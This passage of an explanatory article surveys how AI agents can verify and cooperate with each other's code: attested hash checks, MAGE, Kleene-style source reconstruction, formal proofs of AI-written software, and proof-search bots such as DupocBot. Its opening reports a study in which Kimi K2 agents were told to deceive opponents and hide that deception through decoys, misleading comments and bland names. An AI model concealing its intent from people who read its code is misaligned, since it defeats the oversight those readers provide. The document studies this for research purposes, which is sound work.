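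Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote a new program in each of ten stages, after seeing its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and each program played ten rounds. The agents all ran Kimi K2 and were of three types. One type maximized its score, one maximized it without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and one had permission to deceive and instructions to hide any deception from readers of the code.

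The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses two points. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the agents' tactics. Only the deceptive agents made significant use of feints (programs written mainly to mislead), and they also attempted exploitation most often.

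In the paper's results, the deceptive agents' average payoffs were not substantially higher than their opponents' in either game. They and the plain score-maximizers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. When the researchers simulated populations in which the more successful types spread, the plain maximizers took over in the Coin Game, while both the cooperative and the deceptive types could become stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

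These results don't show that readers can see through deception. The model that classified the tactics had access to each author's written plan, which the opponent never saw. The disguises may also have been poor. In an example from the Coin Game, the plan called for a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, a misleading comment, and bland names to hide a search through the opponent's likely replies. The finished program had neither the decoy nor the comment, and the search was plainly visible under a bland name. Repeated play also gave victims a chance to respond. The programs mostly read their opponents' code in the first stage and then relied more on past results, which a player in a one-shot game can't do.

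In a separate test, another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs. The programs in each pair were written independently and cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The prompt had also suggested falling back on tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, so the high figure may be due more to the programs' shared history than to any comparison of code.

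### Machine-checked proofs of ordinary software

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not try formal verification and called it an open question whether code written by language models could meet machine-checkable safety proofs. In formal verification, an author states precisely what a program must do and proves that it does so for every input the statement covers. A proof checker verifies each step. Some of the best-known verified systems, including the operating system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, each took "person-years" of manual effort (*Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, 2026). Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a checker rejects invalid proofs no matter who or what wrote them.

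Several results from late 2026 support his view. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries and show that, within a model of the processor and operating system, the programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB. Testing could not cover that many inputs.

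Proving that a program does not crash doesn't show that it cooperates under the agreed conditions, since a program can defect without crashing. But OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. That is the same type of claim as "this agent follows the agreed rule", and the rule for a one-shot game would be much simpler than a compression standard.

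In *AlphaProof Code*, published in November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified code that implements the Signal messaging app's protocol. People guided the writing of the specification, and AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. Someone still has to read about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules, because the result depends on them and the checker cannot validate them. A player could reuse the processor rules for many agents and would then need to review only the statement about the game.

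Both projects worked on compiled code, which suits attestation well because the platform measures the compiled program. A proof about the source would leave open whether the compiler translated it correctly. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers every run of a complete Linux program, from launch to exit. Among other conditions, the proof assumes that the program runs on a specific processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The program may also crash during startup. A player who relied on a proof like this would have to confirm that the attested machine met the assumptions and have a rule for cases where the program produces no move.

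The effort of producing proofs remains a problem for large agents. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, and *VeriBase* (2026) notes that generating proofs still takes substantially more resources than generating code. Small programs are less of a problem. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports that a workflow built around Claude Code produced substantial machine-checked proofs across more than thirty algorithms, some of them hard.

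Glass considers it "hopeless in practice" to verify a general program written by an adversary. None of these projects tests that view directly, because nobody wrote the libraries to resist proof. Glass is right about a player who must accept any program, since an adversary could still write code that no one can analyze. But the view is too pessimistic about a player who can set conditions, because that player can defect against any program that comes without a valid proof. A builder who wants to be trusted must then supply the proof, and the 2026 results show that such a builder often can.

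An adversary who faces such conditions will try to get a worthless proof accepted. The adversary might prove a statement that sounds right but allows defection in some case. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. The player should therefore control the wording of the statement to be proved. The adversary might also exploit an error in the checker. Kleppmann thinks it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because checkers are small and themselves verified. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that Lean, the checker that Chaudhuri and colleagues used, has had a soundness bug, an error that could let it accept a false proof, and recommends testing AI-generated proofs before trusting them. For a large deal, a player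 could require the proof to pass a second, independently written checker too.

Many agents' code only passes the game's description to a language model and returns the model's answer. A proof about that code can show that the answer becomes the move, but a player has to examine the model's weights to predict the answer.

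## Programs that check each other's hashes

An attested agent can choose its move without analyzing its counterpart. It looks up the counterpart's hash on a list of approved programs, cooperates if the hash is there, and defects otherwise. Research systems already use checks of this kind. Forough and colleagues write that agents in the Omega system send messages that include an attested identity covering their full software configuration, so that others can verify the agents before admitting them to a shared task.

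### CliqueBot with hashes

The shortest possible list has one entry, the program's own hash. This gives an attested version of CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Tennenholtz used the idea in 2004, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

```python
own = measurement(get_quote("self"))
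peer = receive("counterpart")
if valid(peer) and measurement(peer) == own:
    move = "C"
else:
    move = "D"
send("game", move)
```

The program can't contain its own hash, because writing the hash into the code would change the hash. Instead, the first line requests a quote about the program from the platform and reads the measurement from that quote.

Two copies form a program equilibrium for the same reason as in Tennenholtz's game. If one player switches to any other program, its hash no longer matches, so the remaining copy defects and the player who switched earns at most 1 instead of 3. With hashes, this holds only if the measurement covers everything that determines the move and both quotes arrive.

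*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls equilibria of this kind "extremely fragile". If someone in another community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other. If the platform measures a Python script directly, changing a comment is enough to cause this. Compilers normally discard comments, but a new compiler version can turn the same source into different machine code. The two programs would still follow the same rule, but they would defect against each other and each earn 1 instead of 3.

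The loss grows with the number of versions in use. If k versions are equally common and agents meet at random, each earns 1 + 2/k on average, which is 2 with two versions and 1.2 with ten. The first operator to install a security patch earns 1 instead of 3 against everyone who has not installed it yet.

A longer list can cover several versions, but a one-sided list is dangerous. If A's list includes B's program and B's list does not include A's, A cooperates, B defects, and A gets 0. A builder should therefore list only programs that accept the builder's own program in return. (Programs that search for proofs about each other's behavior don't need lists.)

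### One hash, two moves

A player who knows that its counterpart runs CliqueBot still can't be sure which move the counterpart will make. CliqueBot plays C when it receives a quote with its own hash and D when it receives any other quote, and its measurement is the same in both cases. The move depends on which quote reaches the program, and the counterpart's operator controls the network that delivers it.

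Suppose firms A and B both run CliqueBot. A's operator intercepts B's quote and instead gives its own agent a genuine quote from an unrelated machine. A's agent finds the wrong hash and defects, as its code requires. B's agent receives A's real quote, finds the right hash and cooperates. A gets 5 and B gets 0, although nobody has changed a program or forged a quote.

B's agent therefore needs to check which quote A's agent accepted. Each agent can attach a public key to its quote and use the matching private key to sign a confirmation that names the other agent's public key. If B's agent cooperates only after A's agent has confirmed B's key, A's operator gains nothing by substituting another quote.

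### Two programs that need each other's hash

CliqueBot only has to know its own hash. Two different programs that want to cooperate must each know the other's, and the obvious method fails. Program A compares the counterpart's measurement with a stored value:

```python
PEER = "00"
match = measurement(receive("counterpart")) == PEER
send("game", "C" if match else "D")
```

Program B does the same and also keeps a log:

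```python
PEER = "00"
match = measurement(receive("counterpart")) == PEER
log(match)
send("game", "C" if match else "D")
```

The builders now try to replace each "00" with the right hash. The table uses invented two-character hashes.

| Step | A expects | A's hash | B expects | B's hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build both programs | 00 | 3f | 00 | 91 |
| Write A's hash into B | 00 | 3f | 3f | a7 |
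| Write B's new hash into A | a7 | c8 | 3f | a7 |
| Write A's new hash into B | a7 | c8 | c8 | 5d |

After the third step, A accepts B but B rejects A, so A cooperates and gets 0 while B gets 5. The fourth step reverses their positions. Every further correction to one program makes the value stored in the other out of date.

The builders need hashes a and b such that a = H(A with b inside) and b = H(B with a inside), where H is the hash function. Such a pair may exist, but with 256-bit hashes, finding one by trial would take roughly 2²⁵⁶ attempts. The problem arises only when the programs check each other. If B checks A and A checks no other program, the builders can finish A first and copy its hash into B.

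### Supplying the hashes from outside

*Mutual attestation*, from the documentation of the open-source computing platform Apache Teaclave, presents the same problem as a question of which program to build first. Teaclave relies on outside auditors whom all participants trust. Each program contains only the auditors' public keys, and loads the other programs' hashes and the auditors' signatures when it runs. Imamura also describes an Amazon proposal for a notary service, in which a set number of authorized signers must approve each hash. Both methods remove the circularity, but the auditors or signers can approve any program, including one that defects.

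Other designs don't need an auditor. In one called Decent, each program loads a list of approved hashes after the platform has measured the program. It accepts a counterpart only if the counterpart's hash is on the list and the counterpart has loaded an identical list. Operators can also put the expected hash in a launch-time field, such as MRCONFIGID on Intel's TDX, which the quote reports separately from the measurement. Imamura points out that in either design the program can't determine what code the hashes stand for. A player has to check the list or field as well as the measurement.

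The two sides can also agree to run the same program. Each copy reads its own measurement, as CliqueBot does, and checks that its counterpart's is identical. The program must then contain the code for every role, such as buyer and seller, and the operator chooses a role at launch. The measurement doesn't cover this choice, so a buyer and a seller have the same hash but may play differently, just as the ten-line agent did with two different files.

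The program can put its role in the quote's custom data. Imamura explains that this shows only what role the program reports. The player must confirm in the source that the role can't change after launch, that it selects the behavior, and that the program reports it faithfully. The player should also check what each role does, since one of them might defect even when the hashes match.

### MAGE and shared intermediate hashes

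*MAGE* (Chen and Zhang, 2020) describes a way for different programs to work out each other's hashes without outside help. It works because Intel's SGX hashes a program's memory pages in order using SHA-256, so anyone who has the intermediate state of the hash and the remaining pages can finish the calculation.

1. Each developer reserves a section at the end of the program, which the platform will load last.
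2. A tool hashes everything before that section and records the intermediate state, along with the number of bytes hashed and the section's position.
3. The developers exchange these records and put the same table of records, T, in every program's reserved section.
4. To find B's hash, program A takes B's intermediate state from the table, continues the calculation with T, and finishes it.

A can do the last step because its copy of T is identical to B's. The circularity disappears because T contains only states from before the platform reaches T, which do not depend on T's contents.

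The method takes little compute or storage. On a laptop, deriving one hash took 21.7 microseconds. Supporting up to 85 programs added 62 KB to each one, of which 4 KB was the table and the rest was code. A table for 10,000 programs would take 472 KB.

MAGE requires changes to Intel's development tools, including the loader, so that the table comes last. It also depends on how the platform computes its hash, and each new platform needs its own version. Developers need to share only the intermediate records, not their source code. But if a counterpart's source is secret, deriving its hash doesn't reveal what it does.

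### Programs that reconstruct each other's source

Imamura's method, published in August 2026, gives each program the other's complete source instead of a partial hash. It relies on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938, the second recursion theorem. Write φₑ(x) for the output of program e on input x. For every computable function f(e, x), there is a program e such that

φₑ(x) = f(e, x) for every x.

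In other words, if a behavior requires a program to use its own source, some program has that behavior. To prove this, let S(p, y) be the program obtained by fixing the first input of program p to y. Let q be a program that takes inputs y and x and computes f(S(y, y), x). Let e = S(q, q), which is q with its first input fixed to its own text. Running e on x is the same as running q on inputs q and x, which gives f(S(q, q), x) = f(e, x).

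Raymond Smullyan extended the theorem to groups of programs. For any computable functions f₁ to fₖ, there are programs e₁ to eₖ such that program eᵢ, on input x, outputs fᵢ(e₁, …, eₖ, x). For two players, f₁ could be the rule "compute the hash of e₂, compare it with the counterpart's quote, and cooperate if they match", and f₂ could be the same rule with e₁ in place of e₂.

The practical construction resembles a quine, a program that prints its own source. This is a minimal version for two programs named A and B:

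```python
me = 'A'
T = 'me = {!r}\nT = {!r}\ndef source(name): return T.format(name, T)\n'
def source(name): return T.format(name, T)
```

The string T is a template for the whole program, with gaps for the name and for T itself. The function fills both gaps, so `source('A')` returns this program exactly and `source('B')` returns the same program with B in the first line. Neither program has to contain a finished copy of the other. A real agent would have more lines, which the template would also include.

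Imamura wrote tools that do this automatically for programs with different code. The tools store every program's code in one block of data, put a copy of the block in each program, and add a function that rebuilds any program's source from it. Two programs whose original code totaled 0.9 KB grew to 3.4 KB each.

If the platform measures the source file directly, the agent only has to hash the reconstructed text, but if it measures a built image, the agent must build that image first. In Imamura's test on Nitro Enclaves, the rebuild took seven seconds, roughly 100 times as long as reconstructing and hashing the source. Someone could instead build the image in advance inside another TEE and supply a signed certificate that links the source to the image's hash. The agent would then not have to rebuild the image, but it would have to trust that TEE's hardware.

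The Nitro demonstration derived the expected hashes but did not carry out the full exchange of quotes. Imamura ran a full exchange between two Python programs, but used emulated security chips, which provide no hardware protection. These limitations do not affect the theorem.

An agent built this way can inspect its counterpart's code and check that the counterpart verifies it in return, which a MAGE program can't do. An auditor who has one program's source can reconstruct the whole group. For the same reason, a firm can't join the group without revealing its code to the other members.

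### Identical copies

In *πRA*, Lanckriet, Busi and Devriese analyzed MAGE using a version of the pi-calculus, a formal language for describing programs that communicate. They proved that programs using MAGE are as secure as programs in an idealized system where programs can recognize each other by name. The proof has to allow for an attack that the MAGE paper does not mention, in which the attacker runs extra copies of a program. MAGE can't tell the copies apart because they all have the same hash.

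In one example, a program answers 5 to the first request and 6 to every later one, so a client who asks twice doesn't expect to receive 5 both times. But an attacker who runs two copies of the program can send each request to a different copy. The client then receives 5 twice, even though both copies have the correct hash. Similarly, an operator could run several copies of an agent that promises an exclusive deal to the first partner who passes its check, and each copy could promise the deal to a different partner.

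A client dealing with one program can prevent this attack by setting up a shared key at the start and using it for the whole conversation, which ties the conversation to a single copy. When several parties deal with the same program, they also have to compare keys or agree on one as a group, because each may have set up a key with a different copy. Lanckriet and colleagues do not think MAGE was meant to prevent such attacks. The same precaution applies to any scheme that identifies programs by hash alone.

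### What an update does to the group

Updating one program changes its hash, and the consequences for the others depend on how they learn it.

| Method | What the other participants must do | Who decides whether to accept the new version |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot or a common program | Switch to the new version | Every operator |
| Trusted auditors | Load the new signed hash | The auditors |
| MAGE | Rebuild with a new table | Every developer in the group |
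| Imamura's construction | Rebuild if their program refers to the changed one, directly or through others | The developers of those programs |

Chen and Zhang left out support for updates on purpose. A new version may behave differently, so they want the other developers to inspect it before trusting it again. Auditors make updates easier, but they can approve a bad version without the players noticing. Auditors also have to withdraw approval from old versions, or an operator can keep running one with a known flaw.

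Imamura's current tools rebuild the entire group after any change, but he proves that a smaller rebuild is enough. Suppose A and B check each other, C checks A, and nobody checks C. A change to C then requires rebuilding only C, while a change to A requires rebuilding all three. Two agents that check each other always have to change together. If one operator updates first, the agents will no longer recognize each other, and a player could mistake the resulting defection for a betrayal.

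### Who shows its quote first

One agent usually has to send its quote before it has seen the other's. This does little harm to CliqueBot, because a counterpart that learns it is facing CliqueBot can do no better than run CliqueBot too. But an agent that always cooperates takes a risk, since anyone who knows its code can recognize it from the quote and safely defect.

Agents should withhold anything more sensitive until both checks are complete. In Chen and Zhang's example, one program is to send a secret to another on the same machine. The first program sends a report of its identity with a new public key. The second checks the report and replies with its own, and the first sends the encrypted secret only after checking that reply. SGX also lets the first program address its report so that only a program with a particular measurement can verify it.

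*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a similar exchange. Program A signs the number 42, program B checks A's identity and signs 43, and A then checks B. Hostile software carries the messages between them. The proof shows that any value that passes the check is the right one, but it doesn't guarantee that any message arrives. It covers programs on one machine, not remote attestation.

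If a counterpart sends no quote, the agent should defect. DiGiovanni and Clifton review economic results that support suspicion here. When players can prove what they know, those with good news have a reason to reveal it, and others can treat silence as bad news. This reasoning can fail if disclosure has drawbacks or if some players may be unable to prove anything, and a counterpart might be silent only because it lacks a TEE. But an agent that cooperated with silent counterparts would let any hostile operator avoid the check by withholding its quote.

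An operator can also withhold a message halfway through the exchange. Suppose A's agent sends its quote, and B's agent accepts it, replies with its own quote and plays C. If A's operator discards the reply, A's agent runs out of time and plays D, and A earns 5. B's agent could wait for a signed confirmation before playing C, but A's agent would then have to commit to C when it sent the confirmation, and B's operator could discard the confirmation. Adding messages only changes which operator can cheat, because the sender of the last message never knows whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem.

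The players can avoid it if whoever collects the moves accepts conditional ones. Each agent sends the collector its quote and a signed instruction to play C if the other side's quote contains the approved hash, and D otherwise. The collector applies both instructions together. An operator who withholds a quote then causes mutual defection and gets 1 instead of 3. The players have to trust the collector to follow the instructions, though in a simultaneous game they already trust it not to reveal one player's move to the other.

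### What a match proves

Swapping C and D in the CliqueBot program above produces a program that defects against its own copies and cooperates with everything else. Two copies of it can exchange valid quotes, find that their hashes match, and both defect. The check works as well as it does for CliqueBot, because it establishes only that the other side has the expected code.

If the opponent's hash matches a program's own, both sides follow the same rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that helps only if the rule plays C on a match and nothing else can change the result. CliqueBot's source decides this in a single `if` statement, so a reader can confirm it in seconds. If a program gives the result of the check to a language model and asks it for a move, two copies can match and still defect.

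## Programs that cooperate only on proof of cooperation

A program that compares hashes defects against every program it doesn't recognize, including those that would have cooperated. A builder can avoid this by writing a program that works out what its counterpart will do. This program needs the counterpart's source code, and the attested hash to confirm that the hardware loaded that source. The two programs no longer have to be identical or appear on each other's lists.

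The obvious rule for such a program is "cooperate if and only if the counterpart cooperates with me". This rule gives a clear result against a program that always makes the same move, but not when both players adopt it. Let a and b be the moves of players 1 and 2. The two rules then require a = b and b = a, which is true of both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so even players who know both rules completely can't tell which outcome will occur. If player 2 instead adopts the opposite rule, "cooperate if and only if the counterpart defects", the requirements are a = b and b ≠ a, and no pair of moves meets them.

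The outcome therefore depends on how each program chooses its move. The simplest way is to run the counterpart's program and copy its move, but two programs that do this run each other forever. Programs can avoid this by searching for a proof of cooperation instead, or by stopping the simulation at random.

### DupocBot and the apparent circle

DupocBot's name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a version with no limit on proof length, which they call FairBot. In outline, DupocBot's code is:

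```python
def dupocbot(other):
    claim = "other, given dupocbot, plays C"
    if proof_search(k, other, claim):
        return "C"
    return "D"
```

The function `proof_search` checks whether each string of up to k characters is a valid proof of the claim. The number k is the proof budget. The proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express claims about programs because programs and their runs can be encoded as numbers.

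DupocBot defects against a counterpart that always defects, because the claim that the counterpart cooperates is false and the search for a proof fails. If the counterpart always cooperates, a short proof exists, and DupocBot cooperates as long as its budget is large enough for that proof.

The difficult case is two copies of DupocBot. Each cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other cooperates, and neither has an instruction to go first. With a large enough search budget, both copies cooperate. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty about this case, and about 95% predicted that the searches would run out and both copies would defect. The most common reason they gave was that a proof would have to show that the first copy proves that the second copy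 proves that the first copy proves, and so on without end.

### Löb's theorem, step by step

Here □P means "the proof system has a proof of P". The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if the system can prove □P → P, it can also prove P. This is surprising because □P → P seems harmless for any statement, since it means only that P is true if it is provable.

To apply the theorem, let A be "copy 1 cooperates with copy 2", let B be "copy 2 cooperates with copy 1", and let P be "A and B". We ignore the limit on proof length for now.

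1. Suppose there is a proof of P. One more step turns it into a proof of A or a proof of B.
2. Copy 1 searches for a proof of B, finds it and plays C. Copy 2 searches for a proof of A, finds it and plays C.
3. If P has a proof, P is therefore true, which is □P → P.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the two programs' code, so the proof system can carry out this reasoning itself. It therefore proves □P → P.
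5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
6. Both searches succeed, and both copies cooperate.

The argument treats the copies as separate programs and does not depend on their text being the same, so it would work equally well if one were written in Python and the other in C++.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians can construct much as programmers write a quine. Let Ψ be the sentence "if this sentence has a proof, then P", so Ψ is equivalent to □Ψ → P.

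1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → P has a proof too, because the two are equivalent.
2. The system can check its own proofs, so it can also prove that Ψ has a proof. In other words, □Ψ has a proof.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of P, so □Ψ → □P.
4. We already have □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
5. That is what Ψ says, so we have now proved Ψ.
6. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ is true, and by step 4 so is P.

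A single self-referring sentence replaces the endless chain of proofs about proofs. Critch and colleagues compare this to two institutions that inspect each other's policies and then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement does not force them to cooperate, but the prediction comes true if each has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will.

The same argument can't establish mutual defection. It relies on the line of code that makes DupocBot cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation, and no line makes DupocBot defect when it finds a proof of defection. DupocBot defects only when its search fails. According to Barasz and colleagues, this difference is why the result is mutual cooperation, although the bare rule allowed either outcome.

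### The version with a limited budget

A program that has to move can't search forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. Let □ₙP mean that P has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two copies of DupocBot with budget k cooperate". Suppose the system can prove that

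□_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k above some k₁,

where f(k) is the length limit. Then there is a number k₂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k₂. For DupocBot, f(k) is simply k.

Critch and colleagues list the conditions for a version of this result:

- The proof system can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in a number of characters proportional to log k, as ordinary decimal notation does.
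- It allows abbreviations within a proof.
- It can verify a proof of n characters with another proof of at most e·n characters, where e is a constant.
- The limit f(k) is computable, increases with k, and grows faster than log k.

The proof fits within the budget because a single proof of fixed length covers all large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds only enough characters to write that number. Raising the budget from a million to a billion characters makes a thousand times more room for the proof but adds only a few digits to it.

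Duclaux and colleagues proved the result for a specific proof system and checked it in Lean. They needed no abbreviations, and they replaced the fourth condition with a weaker one that they could prove, which bounds the length of the verifying proof by a polynomial of degree 16. Proving this weaker condition took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines of Lean.

The theorem guarantees that a large enough budget exists but doesn't specify its size. Searching through every string is also impractical. With 100 printable characters, there are about 10²⁰ strings of up to ten characters, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,200 years. But the theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Proof-carrying code would therefore remove the need to search.

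### Why no counterpart can exploit DupocBot

DupocBot plays C only after proving that its counterpart plays C. If its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, no counterpart can earn 5 by exploiting it, at any budget. The most a counterpart can earn is 3, from mutual cooperation, so two copies of DupocBot with large budgets form a program equilibrium.

Critch considers two such programs running in separate rooms and printing their moves at the same moment, so neither's output can affect the other's. Even so, a program can't earn 5 by switching to D at the end, because a program that switches is a different program, and DupocBot would not have found a proof that it cooperates.

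The protection requires that the proof system be sound and that the proved claim cover everything the operator can still change. If the proof system contained a contradiction, it could prove any statement, and a DupocBot with a large enough budget would cooperate with everyone. If DupocBot accepted a proof that the ten-line agent cooperates when the "friendly" file is loaded, the operator could load a different file and earn 5.

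For counterparts that randomize their moves, Critch and colleagues describe a variant that searches for a proof that the counterpart cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. With large search budgets and q of at least one half, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. The variant gives up some protection, since at that q a counterpart that defects 5% of the time also passes its test.

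In the eight-program library that Duclaux and colleagues studied, DupocBot was the only program that appeared in every equilibrium where cooperation was certain under full transparency. Both players chose it at least one time in nine in each of these equilibria.

### CupodBot and the effect of swapping two letters

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DupocBot with C and D exchanged:

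```python
def cupodbot(other):
    claim = "other, given cupodbot, plays D"
    if proof_search(k, other, claim):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. If its proof system is sound, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, which makes it seem the more generous program. But two copies with large budgets defect against each other. The argument from Löb's theorem is the same as before, with "both copies defect" as the statement P, because CupodBot defects when it finds a proof of defection.

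Critch and colleagues warn that if institutions cooperate only because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection, revealing how they work can lead them to defect. They advise such institutions to first adopt a policy of cooperating when they can confirm that the other side will. The same advice applies to a builder who is about to publish an agent's source code.

The table shows what happens in several pairings, with the payoffs used throughout.

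| Player 1 | Player 2 | Moves | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot, large budget | DupocBot, large budget | C, C | 3, 3 |
| CupodBot, large budget | CupodBot, large budget | D, D | 1, 1 |
| DupocBot, any budget | CupodBot, same budget | D, C | 5, 0 |
| CupodBot, budget of 10 characters | Always defects | C, D | 0, 5 |
| CupodBot, budget of a billion characters | Always defects | D, D | 1, 1 |

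With a budget of ten characters, CupodBot cannot complete even the simplest proof, so it cooperates with a program that visibly always defects. Increasing the budget, which is a single number in the code, corrects this.

The outcome of a match between DupocBot and CupodBot was an open problem until 2026. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs' apparent symmetry suggests that they make opposite moves but doesn't prove it. Exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker, so a proof about one program might have no equally short counterpart about the other.

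Duclaux and colleagues solved this by designing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. It is Peano arithmetic with two extra symbols, one for each move, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The argument then has four steps:

1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot plays C. Exchanging the symbols, and with them the two programs, turns this into a proof that DupocBot plays D, which is what CupodBot searches for. Since the budgets are equal, the two searches either both succeed or both fail.
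3. If both succeed, DupocBot plays C and CupodBot plays D. If both fail, DupocBot plays D and CupodBot plays C.
4. Nobody can exploit DupocBot, so the first outcome is impossible.

The result holds at every budget in this proof system. CupodBot always gets 0, and a larger budget doesn't help it.

### What a failed search means

In that match, each program searches for a proof of a true statement and fails to find one. DupocBot defects, but CupodBot finds no proof of this, so it cooperates. DupocBot, in turn, finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates. Failing to find a proof that an opponent will make one move therefore does not show that it will make the other.

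A program can't always get around this by proving that its counterpart's search fails, because the proof may be too long. To show this, Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that searches, with budget k, for a proof that it will play D. It plays C if it finds one and D otherwise. The search can't succeed, because the program would then play C and the proof would be false. So the program plays D. If a proof of at most k characters could always show what a program does when its search with budget k fails, such a proof would show that this program plays D. The search would then have found that proof, which is a contradiction.

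This limit affects programs that seem easy to read. One program in the same paper cooperates with every counterpart except CupodBot, which it checks for with a proof search. The program always cooperates with DupocBot. Nobody knows whether DupocBot cooperates in return, because it would have to prove, within its budget, that a search with the same budget fails. The researchers settled 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, and the other nine depend on an unsolved problem about the length of such proofs. A builder can avoid this uncertainty by having a program cooperate when a check succeeds, such as a direct comparison, instead of when a search finds nothing.

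Specialists can also misjudge how these programs behave. Critch and colleagues proposed one called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my counterpart defects", and stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. If DIMCID defects, the statement is automatically true, because its "if" part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists whatever the counterpart does.

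### Simulation with a random stopping chance

A program can also run its counterpart, provided that the chain of simulations eventually stops. The ε-grounded Fair Bot, which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2019, makes it stop by cooperating outright with a small probability ε:

```python
def groundedbot(other):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "C"
    return other(groundedbot)
```

When two copies meet, the first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first again, and so on until one cooperates without simulating the other. Each program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. The chance of exactly n nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 for ε = 0.1 and 99 for ε = 0.01.

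A smaller ε makes the program slower, but a large one makes it profitable to defect. Suppose a player submits a program that defects with probability q each time it runs. The counterpart copies a separate run of that program with probability 1 − ε, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)q. Compared with the 3 points from mutual cooperation, the player gains 2 when only it defects, loses 3 when only the counterpart defects, and loses 2 when both do. Its average payoff is

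3 + 2q − 3(1 − ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

When q is small, the last term hardly matters, and a player gains by defecting if 2 > 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε > 1/3. If ε ≤ 1/3, no value of q yields more than 3, so two copies are in equilibrium.

| ε | Average number of nested simulations | Payoff from always defecting | Payoff from defecting 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.40 | 2.92 |
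| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.99 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.60 | 3.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.05 |

A player can already gain by defecting occasionally when ε is 0.4, because the counterpart often copies a run in which the player's program cooperated. A builder who considered only players who always defect would miss this and conclude that any ε up to 0.5 is safe. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a limit of 2/3, but for a game in which defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5.

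This program doesn't have DupocBot's full protection. Against a program that always defects, it still cooperates with probability ε and gets 0 each time, so it averages 1 − ε. The simulation never finishes if the counterpart's program doesn't, so the builder needs a time limit and a rule for what to do when it expires. As with any black-box test, the counterpart also must not be able to tell the simulation from the game.

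With three players, each copy has two others to simulate, so new simulations can start faster than random stopping ends them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that for ε below one half, the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 11% when ε is 0.1. The paper solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. Each simulated program receives a shortened sequence, so every branch ends. If the programs also store results instead of recomputing them, the average running time is finite.

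In some three-player games, programs of this type can't sustain cooperation without shared random numbers. In the paper's example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. One of them can get 14 by defecting, unless the other two both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. If that pirate's program defects three quarters of the time, the others detect this independently and may not both respond. The pirate then averages at least 10.66 pieces, whichever punishment the others use, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

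### Which programs cooperate with one another

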